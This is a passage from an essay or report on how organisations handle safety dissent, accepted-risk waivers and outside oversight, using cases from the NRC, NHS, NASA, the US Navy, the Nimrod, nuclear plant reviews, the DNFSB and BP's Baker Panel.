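A later survey of people who had filed non-concurrences produced much worse results. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that 75 per cent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work, and 25 per cent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The first three figures match six, five and two people out of eight, so they may reflect very few people's experiences. They also contrast with the NRC's survey of those who had filed differing professional opinions, six of whom said they had received an award.

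The surveys of the whole workforce are more reliable, and their results are not reassuring. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) received responses from 2,561 employees, or 70 per cent of the staff. The dissent procedures were among the agency's three weakest areas, partly because people feared the consequences of using them, and their scores were lower than in 2009 and 2012. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) repeated the survey, scores had fallen in every area it measured, though less for the dissent procedures than for most others. Non-supervisory employees rated the procedures clearly lower than managers did, which matters because managers decide whether the procedures need fixing.

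Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, quotes further results from an internal study that the NRC released with redactions. In 2015, only 68 per cent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. The study's author, who had managed both dissent procedures, thought there might have been five reports of reprisal in three years. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, but the figures come from the NRC's own study.

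Five possible cases in three years is not many at an agency of more than 3,000 people, but it could be a substantial share of the few people who file. Colleagues also hear about such cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes a participant in an NRC focus group who described the unwritten policy as "you will not — not concur."

### Faster answers

In March 2026 the NRC overhauled both procedures, largely to make them quicker. A non-concurrence had typically taken 59 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion falls from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else until they finish it, and a new screening tool ranks each issue by safety importance. The agency will also check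 whether it has already dealt with the same issue. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, cases took an average of 7.5 days.

The pressure for this came partly from outside the NRC. The ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, directed the agency to keep the effect of a dissent on its schedules in proportion to the safety issue at stake. Many former insiders agree with that aim. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), which drew on discussions with former commissioners, executives and staff, recommended quicker decisions, ways to settle disputes without escalating them, and less effort on minor issues.

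A fast review can help the dissenter as well as the agency. At Palo Verde, a decision within 21 working days could have come while the reactor was still running with one working generator. Long reviews probably also discourage people from filing, since few want to spend half a year in a formal dispute with their managers.

The check for repeated issues is more worrying, because drift consists of the same issue coming back, as O-ring damage did before Challenger. Harrison had proposed a sensible limit in 2018: managers could deal briefly with a repeated issue only if there was no new information and they were confident that the earlier review had been thorough and correct. But this limit depends heavily on what managers count as new. Someone who has already accepted burned O-rings won't count another one as new information, even though it is relevant to whether the original design works.

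The safety ranking carries less risk of this kind, as long as it starts from the original requirements. An objection to the shuttle's booster joint would have ranked near the top based on NASA's official classification of the joint, but perhaps much lower based on what managers believed about it.

### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's National Health Service has tried to reduce staff's fear of speaking up by giving them someone to talk to outside their line of management. *Freedom to Speak Up*, a 2015 review by the barrister Robert Francis of how the service treated whistleblowers, recommended that every NHS organisation appoint such a person, now called a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. A Guardian listens to a worker's concern, takes it to someone who can act on it, and checks that the worker gets a reply. Guardians do not investigate or decide cases. A National Guardian's Office has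 trained them and published figures on their work.

People are using these channels more. Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18, about 32,000 in 2023–24 and about 38,000 in 2024–25. Fewer than one in five of the 2023–24 cases involved patient safety or the quality of care. A larger share involved colleagues' behaviour or staff wellbeing, so most of the growth is little evidence of whether technical or clinical warnings reach decision-makers.

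Staff in general have not come to feel safer speaking up either. In the NHS Staff Survey, which hundreds of thousands of people answer each year, about 66 per cent said in 2020 that they felt safe speaking up about any concern. The figure dropped to about 62 per cent in 2021 and hardly moved over the next three years. Only about half were confident that their organisation would address a concern. Confidence might have fallen further without the Guardians, given the pandemic and the state of hospital staffing, but the fivefold rise in cases probably does not reflect growing confidence.

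In July 2025 the government decided to close the National Guardian's Office and move its functions elsewhere, while keeping the local Guardians. It was acting on a review by Penny Dash, who had found too many overlapping bodies working on patient safety. Making hospital leaders responsible for listening to their own staff has some merit. But the local Guardians work for the organisations they may have to challenge, and the national office gave them support from outside.

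### Evidence from companies

A much larger study suggests that internal reporting can do some good. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) draws on more than a million reports from employees of American public companies, collected by NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other firms. Where employees used the system more, companies later had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements over three years.

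This is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company, but it does not show that the reports caused the improvement. Well-run companies may encourage reporting and also get sued less for other reasons, and statistical controls can only partly rule this out. Most of the reports also concerned misconduct, such as harassment or theft, which usually breaks a rule that everyone accepts. An engineer who objects to a worn seal often has a harder argument to win, because the objection challenges a judgement that colleagues made in good faith.

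### Assigned critics and sincere ones

If people are reluctant to dissent, an organisation could appoint a devil's advocate, who would have little reason to fear retaliation for arguing the other side. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone.

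A sincere dissenter seems to do better still. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had small groups discuss a problem with either someone who really held the minority view or someone playing that role. The sincere dissenters led the others to think of more and better solutions. Role-players did less well even when they believed what they were arguing. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. One likely reason is that people can treat a role-player's objections as an exercise and still feel they have considered the other side.

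Unlike a launch decision, these were short discussions among people with nothing at stake, and the 2001 experiment with Brown and Rogers measured the ideas people produced rather than whether they reversed a decision. Still, the results favour NASA's instruction that technical authorities look for people who already disagree. An appointed critic is better than none, but a poor substitute for an engineer who has seen the damaged part and is worried about it.

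### NASA's staff dissent of 2025

In July 2025 NASA employees tried to use formal dissent against the agency's whole direction. *The Voyager Declaration*, a letter to the interim administrator, Sean Duffy, objected to cutting staff and research, closing missions that Congress had funded and withdrawing from international projects. It also opposed any change to the technical authorities "driven by anything other than safety and mission assurance". NASA had suggested at a staff meeting in June that changes were coming. More than 280 current and former employees signed, according to FLYING, some anonymously for fear of retaliation. They stated that the letter was a formal dissent, addressed to Duffy because the Administrator is the last step in the chain.

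FLYING reported that the administration defended its priority of human space exploration and dismissed the dissenters. This public rebuttal was an answer of sorts, but it fell well short of the procedure at Goddard, where the two sides first agree on what the disagreement is and then set out the risks of the decision before anyone rules on it.

The letter did not visibly change the decisions either. The staff cuts went ahead. Congress rejected the overall budget reduction, but lawmakers of both parties and industry groups were already objecting to it. In 2026 Isaacman promised to preserve the independence of each technical authority, as the signatories would have wanted, but there is little reason to credit the letter.

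This case was unusual, and a poor test of how NASA handles an engineer's objection to a valve or a launch date. The procedure works by taking a dispute to a more senior manager who has less invested in the original decision. These dissenters were objecting to the policy of the White House and of NASA's own leaders, and they began at the top of the chain. Nobody else inside NASA can overrule the Administrator's rejection of a dissent.

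## Does re-examining accepted risks restore the original standard?

A dissent channel depends on somebody objecting, but after a few years there may be nobody left who objects to an accepted risk. Re-baselining does not require an objection, because reviewers reopen every accepted risk and judge it against the original requirement.

Re-baselining can be hard to tell from a baseline shift from the outside, since both involve meetings, evidence and signatures. Suppose a rule requires a pipe wall to be 10 millimetres thick, an old waiver allows 9, and inspectors now measure 8.5. A reviewer who compares the pipe with the waiver sees half a millimetre of extra wear and will probably approve it, while one who compares it with the rule has to justify a shortfall of 1.5 millimetres and may wonder why anyone allowed 9. NASA compared its O-rings with deviations it had already accepted, and developers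 deliberately do something similar when they replace a model's reference policy during training.

Reviewers who go back to the rule can still approve the pipe, because the rule may be stricter than necessary. But they must also be able to refuse approval, and in many reviews they can't.

### The shuttle's critical items

After the Challenger accident, NASA re-examined the risks it had accepted. Its critical items list named the shuttle parts whose failure could kill the crew, destroy the vehicle or end the mission. A part without the backups NASA required could fly only under a waiver, supported by a written rationale for keeping it. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the agency rescinded all of these waivers, and engineers had to analyse each part, apply again and redesign any part that failed the review. Other contractors repeated the analysis in parallel, but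 they were not all independent of one another, since Rockwell checked Martin Marietta's fuel tank while Martin Marietta checked Rockwell's engines.

NASA formally had the power to say no, but the final decision belonged to the director of the shuttle programme, who was also responsible for getting the shuttle flying again.

The Presidential Commission had asked for an outside audit of this work. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) was favourable about NASA's overall effort, but its committee found no objective criteria for granting or refusing a waiver. In the meetings the committee audited, nobody formally approved or disapproved anything. A waiver apparently went through if the discussion ended without anyone being assigned more work. NASA said the minutes recorded the approval.

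The rationales came mainly from the engineers responsible for the design, who tended to defend it. The 1982 case for flying on one working O-ring cited 1,076 successful tests of Titan joints but left out the differences between the two designs and the erosion that had already occurred on both. Nobody updated the case as more rings burned. After the accident, NASA told its engineers to keep the rationales current, but some of those the committee interviewed seemed unaware of the rule, and many regarded updating as bookkeeping.

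Meanwhile, new rules made engineers analyse individual components, and by November 1987 NASA expected the number of items in the list's most critical categories to rise from 2,369 to 4,686. Part of this increase was real progress, because engineers were finding previously missed failures that could cause the loss of a shuttle. But the committee worried that if senior managers gave thousands of items equal attention, they would have less for the most likely failures.

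NASA ordered 159 changes before the next flight. Relatively few of the early changes came from the waiver review, because engineers and astronauts had drawn up their own lists of urgent problems soon after the accident. The review led to more as it continued. It seems to have been better at finding new risks than at withdrawing permission for known ones.

The results of the review after Challenger then became the new baseline. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 5,396 hazards on the list, including 4,222 in the most critical categories. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, each a decision to accept a risk that could destroy the shuttle. More than 36 per cent of the waivers, well over 1,100, had not been reviewed in ten years. Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005) reported that most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from the review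 after Challenger. Surviving such a thorough examination probably made them harder to question.

The board also found hazard reports that accepted a risk "based on experience from previous flights", the same reasoning NASA had used for the O-rings. When foam hit a booster in 2002, managers justified the next flight by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. The chair of the mission's management team went back to that justification and called it "lousy" only after foam had struck Columbia.

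After the Columbia accident, NASA re-examined its waivers and over two years cut them from nearly 6,000 to about 500. According to Kelly, reviewers removed hundreds for parts that no longer flew, as well as duplicates and waivers for equipment that engineers had since redesigned. This was worth doing because a team investigating the shuttle after an engine malfunction in 1999 had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, hid the accepted risks from the managers deciding whether to launch. But removing a waiver for a discarded part doesn't mean rejecting a current risk, so the 90 per cent cut is weak evidence of how many current risks NASA had stopped accepting.

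### Lapsed certificates in the US Navy

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program keeps uncertified submarines out of deep water. The navy was much less strict with its surface ships in Japan. In the summer of 2017, two of them, the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain, collided with merchant vessels, and seventeen sailors died.

A warship's crew has to renew its certificates in areas such as seamanship, navigation and damage control. Crews of the Japan-based ships did this on a 24-month cycle and had to fit the training between operations. If a certificate lapsed and the crew couldn't renew it quickly, the captain wrote a risk assessment mitigation plan. The plan had to cover the danger of operating without the certificate, ways to reduce that danger and how the crew would requalify. Headquarters then decided whether to use the ship.

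Such plans should have been rare. Yet the share of certifications that the Japan-based ships had completed fell from 93 per cent in 2014 to 62 per cent in 2016, according to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). GAO found that 37 per cent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7 per cent two years earlier. Federal News Network reported that more than two-thirds of the expired certificates had been out of date for at least five months. According to GAO figures published by GantNews, 15 of the Fitzgerald crew's 22 certifications had expired, as had 7 of the McCain crew's.

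Almost every plan listed lack of training time as the cause and rescheduling the training as the remedy. The ships were just as busy afterwards, so this did little to solve the problem. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Post-Collision Review* (2017) quotes the Navy's reviewers, who noted that operational demands had led to the cancellation of 84 training events and said that leaders had "marginalized the standard". The plans had become what the reviewers called an "administrative acknowledgement" that the certificates were out of date.

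Headquarters could have kept a ship in port, but it treated every task as a priority, and no independent organisation oversaw certification. As long as the ships returned safely, each decision to send them out seemed to confirm the one before. Bryan Clark, a retired submariner, said in Defense News' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017) that a temporary measure seemed to have become the way the fleet operated. Several retired senior officials had never heard of the plans.

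The Navy's response came close to pure re-baselining. It decided to cancel every existing plan until inspectors had assessed all the Japan-based ships. The assessment took two days, starting in port with a check of crew numbers, qualifications, training plans and equipment. According to U.S. Pacific Command, a ship that failed the first day could not go to sea for the second. A refusal therefore took effect immediately. It also mattered that the old permission ended before the review began, because captains could not rely on it while they waited.

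Restoring the original standard would not have been enough, because the Navy had to improve its tests as well as enforce them. The cruiser Antietam held a valid seamanship certificate when it ran aground in Tokyo Bay in January 2017. The Navy's certification exercises for navigation and seamanship did not test how a crew tracked nearby ships or handled equipment failures on the bridge. These omissions were serious, since Fitzgerald's crew had failed to track the traffic around it and McCain's had wrongly believed that the steering had failed. A crew whose certificates were all current could have made the same mistakes.

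The U.S. Navy has made some progress. After discussions with officers aboard 12 ships for a later review of ship-driving training, GAO recommended that the Navy routinely assess how well officers drive ships and set standard criteria for qualifying them. Evidently GAO did not think the Navy was yet doing either adequately. The Navy also introduced a policy to reduce fatigue. All its ships reported following the policy, but informal feedback suggested that compliance was uneven when crews were busiest. This uneven compliance is a much smaller problem than the lapsed certificates, though it has a similar cause.

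### The Nimrod's safety case

Nobody had knowingly accepted the risk that destroyed an RAF Nimrod in 2006. The maritime patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the British government in 2009, traced the danger to design changes over two decades. A review of waivers would have missed it because no one had recorded it as an exception.

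The Ministry of Defence had already paid for a more thorough search for hazards. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and the ministry's own Nimrod team prepared a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They had to look for hazards throughout the aircraft, including the bay where the fire later started. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

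Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. Their job then became documenting its safety. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ gave its support without checking the work properly. BAE, QinetiQ or the ministry could in principle have called the hot duct an unacceptable hazard, but none did, and the exercise led to no withdrawal that could have prevented the fire. The RAF stopped using the hot-air system in flight only after the accident. It later gave up refuelling Nimrods in the air and retired the patrol fleet in 2010.

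Haddon-Cave criticised this safety case and the habits that produced it, but he did not want to abolish safety cases. He suggested calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for what could go wrong. Renaming them is a fairly weak remedy, but the diagnosis is convincing. Thirty years of flying had not shown that the duct was safe, and anyone who started from that record had little reason to examine the duct closely.

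### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

Many countries require the owner of a nuclear power plant to review the plant's safety about every ten years. The owner does most of the work and the regulator judges the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends comparing the plant with current standards and practice, so a plant that meets its original licence can still fall short. This makes these reviews stricter than ordinary re-baselining.

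France separates the two comparisons. Its operator, EDF, first checks that a reactor still meets the rules that apply to it, including whether ageing or past modifications have introduced faults. It then reassesses those rules in light of newer designs, accidents elsewhere and better knowledge of hazards such as earthquakes and floods. The first comparison should reveal drift, while the second can show that the original standard was too low.

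The reviews have forced some expensive work. In 2011 the French regulator allowed the older reactor at Fessenheim to run for another ten years on condition that EDF thickened its concrete base. The base was thinner than at other French plants, and in a severe accident molten fuel might have burned through it. EDF did the work in 2013. In 2021 the regulator set conditions for running 32 of the country's oldest reactors beyond 40 years, aiming to bring their safety as close as reasonably possible to that of a new design. EDF has to add ways to spread and cool a molten core, and extra cooling equipment that can survive extreme events.

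Here the regulator usually approves with conditions, which is often more useful than refusing, since the country still needs the electricity. The weakness is the phrase "reasonably possible", because owners and regulators can argue for a long time over what an old building can accommodate. EDF may also spread some of the required work over several years after each review. Ten years is a long time to leave a fault undetected, so these reviews can only supplement ordinary inspections.

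Japan also had ten-year reviews, but before 2011 its regulator had no general legal power to make old plants meet new standards. In February 2011 the regulator approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami struck the following month. A better review might not have predicted the size of the wave, but even a regulator that had noticed the danger would have had to rely largely on persuading the owner.

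The United States does not require these reviews. The NRC inspects plants continuously and changes its rules when it learns something new, but new requirements for an existing plant usually have to pass a cost-benefit test first. This protects owners from endless demands for small improvements. It also means the regulator generally has to make the case for a change, while a French owner has to explain every ten years why an old reactor should differ from a modern one.

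### Orion's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, its uncrewed flight around the Moon, in December 2022 with charred material missing from more than 100 places on its heat shield. Pieces of the coating had broken off, though the designers had expected it to wear away gradually. NASA said a crew would have been safe. The agency had faced this situation before, when a part did not perform as expected on a flight that otherwise went well.

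This time NASA looked for the cause before flying again. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then made its final descent, a method that lets it land more accurately. After many tests on heated samples, engineers concluded that gas had kept forming inside the coating between the two dips. The coating was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked the charred surface. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director, agreed.

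By then technicians had already fitted the same type of shield to the Artemis II capsule, which would carry four people. Replacing it would have caused a long delay. In December 2024 NASA chose to keep the shield and change the flight path, so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. It also planned a more porous coating for later capsules. In effect, NASA was willing to use once more a shield it would not have chosen for a new spacecraft.

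That was still effectively a waiver. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat protection, objected that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it. In January 2026 Isaacman, who had recently taken charge of NASA, reviewed the evidence with the agency's engineers and invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to question them. Camarda remained opposed, but Olivas came to support the flight, and Isaacman let it go ahead. This review was better than most because Isaacman had not made the original choice and heard from someone who thought it was wrong. But the rocket was nearly ready to launch, so a refusal would have been very costly.

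The crew returned safely in April 2026, and NASA's first inspections found much less material missing than after Artemis I. The shield's condition is better evidence than the safe landing, because engineers had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage. Boeing's Starliner capsule, by contrast, carried a crew in 2024 before anyone had fully explained its earlier thruster faults. One flight cannot show how much margin Orion's shield had left, and the result does not justify using the old coating again.

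### What makes a review real

Whether re-examination restores the original standard depends largely on what happens if the reviewers do nothing. If an exception stays in force until somebody argues successfully against it, a busy organisation will keep it, as NASA did with its waivers in the 1990s. If it expires on a fixed date, the people who want to keep it have to make the case for renewing it. The National Research Council suggested going further for the shuttle. NASA was waiving an average of two launch criteria at each launch, and the committee wanted a list of criteria that nobody could waive. That may be too rigid for most requirements, but a short list would at least save people from negotiating over the most important ones on launch day.

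Reviewers also need to be able to refuse approval. The admirals responsible for Japan had more missions than ready ships, and an honest review of each certificate would have left some missions undone. If nobody will cancel a mission, buy a spare part or delay a launch, even independent, conscientious reviewers will feel pressure to find a reason to approve. An organisation re-examining its risks should therefore decide beforehand what it will give up if some of them prove unacceptable.

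It also helps if reviewers write down in advance what would make them refuse to accept a risk. For the O-rings, this could have been any erosion. For Orion, it might be losing a certain amount of heat shield material despite the new flight path. Without such a limit, people can keep justifying the risk by adjusting their explanation to fit each new result.

The effect of even a good review fades, because the next review naturally starts from its conclusions. Reviewers will save time by reading the last approval first, and they may well find it persuasive. They would do better to start with the original requirement and the current condition of the equipment, and read the earlier approval only after forming their own view.

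## What can an outside safety board achieve?

Most reviewers of NASA's waivers and the Nimrod's safety case worked for, or were paid by, the organisations whose risks they were judging. An external safety board does not answer to the managers it reviews, but it can rarely order them to do anything. Its influence depends on who has to listen. NASA's panel can only advise. The board for America's nuclear weapons plants gives advice that the Energy Secretary must answer in public. BP appointed its own panel after a refinery explosion, and the nuclear power industry set up an institute whose ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance.

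### NASA's panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, founded in 1968, advises NASA's administrator, who appoints its members, and also reports to Congress. According to NASA, the members watch its operations and decision-making and talk to managers, employees and contractors. But they cannot stop a launch, and NASA may decline their recommendations. They can only persuade the administrator or embarrass the agency before the public and the politicians who fund it.

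An outside panel's warning did not prevent the Columbia accident. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just finished chairing NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He was worried more about the years ahead than the next flight, and feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin. His warning described drift well but identified no particular fault for NASA to fix. Columbia broke up ten months later. Critics in Congress called the panel ineffective, and all its members resigned in September 2003.

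The panel's advice on Artemis III was much more specific. NASA planned for the mission to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in a SpaceX lander that would need refuelling in orbit. The crew would also be the first to use new spacesuits and to dock the Orion capsule with the lander. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports that the panel objected to this "stacking of firsts", which left less margin if any of them went wrong. The panel also doubted that such a tall lander could safely touch down on rough, badly lit ground.

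NASA's safety panel first raised concerns about the number of untried steps in the Artemis III plan in its report for 2023, and it recommended a review of the plan at a public meeting on 19 December 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. Its annual report of 25 February 2026, quoted by SpaceQ, concluded that the mission as planned "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety". Two days later NASA changed the plan so that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin were building. The first landing would move to Artemis IV in 2028.

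Isaacman did not credit the panel with this. He said he agreed with every point in the report, but called them "pretty obvious observations" and said of the panel, "I can't say we actually collaborated on it". *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program (2026)* adds that he had been discussing the new plan with industry for several weeks. There was also a practical reason for the change, since neither lander would have been ready to carry a crew to the Moon in 2027, as The Space Review points out.

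The report in February therefore came too late to have caused the change. The panel's earlier advice may still have contributed. It had been public since December, when Isaacman took office, and he had been talking to the panel's members. He also had little reason to defend the old plan, which he had not designed. Members of Congress could also use the panel's advice to judge the new plan. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the plan because it appeared consistent with that advice, while the committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, wanted to know how NASA would deal with the panel's recurring findings. Still, NASA kept the old plan for about two years after the panel first objected, and dropped it only when the landers were running late anyway.

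By October 2026 the panel had similar worries about Artemis IV. In *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV*, Smith (2026) reports that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing before astronauts use a lander. The test lander must restart its engine on the Moon but does not have to return to lunar orbit, which a crew would need to do to get home. Nobody has yet transferred very cold propellant between spacecraft on the scale this mission requires. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said members had been told that fuelling the lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that it would take six to eight.

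The panel said it would soon open a formal recommendation that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives and perhaps its design. It also wanted a detailed test plan for every objective, including those of the uncrewed flights. It had made a similar recommendation the year before for Artemis III "and subsequent missions". Adding the docking flight had reduced the number of things to be done for the first time on the landing mission, but many remained.

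The next day Isaacman gave a speech on Artemis. In the prepared text, which Cowing (2026) published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he promised that "endless deliberation" would not take precedence over building and flying hardware. He also rejected the idea that more time, more money and fewer flights make NASA's work safer. He has a point about flying less, and the panel also wants regular flights. But its main request was for more testing before the landing, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that day that NASA was still aiming for 2028. If the landers are late again, the panel will be asking NASA to give up that date, and it cannot force NASA to do so.

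### The nuclear weapons board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The department both runs these sites and regulates their nuclear safety, so it is in much the same position as a shuttle manager who could waive his own launch constraint. Congress set up the board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The president fills the board's five seats with the Senate's consent. Its engineers review designs and safety analyses, and some work permanently at the larger sites.

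Like NASA's panel, the board cannot give orders. Exchange Monitor notes that it has no regulatory authority and that the department need not follow its recommendations. The difference is that the Energy Secretary must normally answer a formal recommendation within 45 days and state publicly which parts the department accepts. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm its advice, and the secretary has to decide again. Once the secretary accepts a recommendation, the department must produce a plan to carry it out. Managers can still refuse, but they cannot leave a recommendation unanswered, as NASA and Thiokol managers left several of the O-ring memos.

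Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, at least in part. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium facility could expose people outside the site to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The secretary accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened parts of the building. But finishing the work is harder than accepting a recommendation, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes how the board was still reporting to the department on the facility's safety in October 2025.

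The department sometimes rejects the board's recommendations. In 2019 it turned down one about protecting workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina from a large release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it considered the improvements it was already making sufficient. The board repeated its advice but could do little more.

All of this depends on the board's access to information. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed what its staff and contractors could share with the board. Congress strengthened the board's right to information by law the following year, and in 2022 the two sides signed an access agreement. The dispute has since returned. In the summer of 2026 the board's chair wrote to Congress that the department had refused it unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases, according to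 *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). The schedules may be the most serious loss, because an inspector who doesn't know when dangerous work will take place can hardly watch it and has to rely on the site's own account afterwards. Outside evaluators of AI models can face the same difficulty, because the developer controls what they see.

The board has also nearly run out of members. It needs three to make formal decisions. It lost that quorum in October 2023, regained it in 2024, and lost it again in early 2025 when Joyce Connery, a former chair, retired. The board's inspector general found that the board had not had all five members since before the pandemic (DNFSB OIG, 2025). The acting chair's term ended in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board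 tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

Congress unintentionally contributed to this. The law that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from serving past the end of their terms, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains. A member may stay on to preserve a quorum, but by October 2025 the board had no quorum, so this exception no longer applied.

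The law allows for a temporary shortage of members, though not for one this long. The Spokesman-Review reported GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum the board could offer the department "only nonbinding advice". The department never had to obey the board's recommendations, but it did have to answer them. In August 2026, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, published on the campaigning site nuclear-news, reported that the board still had only one member and could not issue formal recommendations. Its engineers continue to inspect and report. Before leaving, the acting chair gave senior staff limited powers, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. But the board has for now lost the power to issue recommendations that the department must answer, which set it apart from NASA's panel.

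This has happened while the department is trying to produce more weapons parts, including plutonium cores at Los Alamos. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by a group that campaigns for disarmament, argues that the department is also trying to weaken its own safety rules. In September 2026 a committee of New Mexico legislators from both parties voted unanimously to write to the Energy Secretary and the president about an "urgent threat" from looser rules and obstructed oversight, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). Production pressure is rising while the outside check is at its weakest, though this does not prove that an accident is more likely at any particular plant. Neither Joe Biden's administration nor Donald Trump's kept the board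 fully staffed, and an administration that finds the board inconvenient can weaken it this way without abolishing it.

### BP's panel and its independent expert

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, and flammable liquid spilled from a vent and caught fire near trailers full of contractors. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents but does not punish companies, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its American refineries. BP agreed and appointed an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state.

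BP chose the members of the Baker Panel, but the panel's report was still tough. The panel visited all five of BP's US refineries, hired technical consultants, interviewed hundreds of people and surveyed the workforce. In January 2007 it reported serious weaknesses at every refinery. BP had concentrated on personal safety (preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents) and had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that the refineries were safe. But that rate is a poor measure of process safety (keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment), because a refinery can go years with hardly any injuries while its alarms and valves deteriorate.

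The panel made ten recommendations, which BP promised to carry out. To hold the company to this promise, the panel asked it to engage an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to BP's directors instead of its refinery managers. In 2007 BP chose Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel. Wilson visited the refineries, checked progress against each recommendation and wrote annual reports that BP published. Few boards have had anything like this. Most disband after making their recommendations, leaving managers to decide when the work is finished.

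BP did improve the refineries. It spent heavily on equipment and training, and began measuring process safety directly. But the work at Texas City was slow. Wilson could report delays to the directors, while the federal workplace safety regulator could fine BP for them. In October 2009 the regulator proposed a fine of more than $87 million, then the largest in its history, mainly for hazards that BP had agreed to fix after the explosion but had not. BP contested the fine, and later paid about $50 million to settle the part that covered those hazards.

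Then on 20 April 2010 a BP oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The fire on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, killed 11 people, and the well leaked for almost three months. The mandate of the Baker Panel and Wilson covered only five refineries, and drilling belonged to a different division of the company, so neither had missed any warning on the rig.

Some of the panel's findings would have applied offshore too. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated both accidents, found the same reliance on injury rates that had misled BP at Texas City. Before the blowout, BP's directors had been receiving reports on this mistake for three years. They could have asked for an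 equivalent review of drilling, but they had no outside expert assigned to examine it. BP appointed one in 2012 to track the recommendations of its own investigation into the blowout.

The Baker Panel's record is better read as a warning about how boards get their mandates than as a failure, since the panel had no mandate to prevent the later accident. After an accident, people naturally investigate the place where it happened, and the reforms then cover only that place. The next accident may well happen somewhere else under the same senior managers and budget pressure.

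### The nuclear industry's own institute

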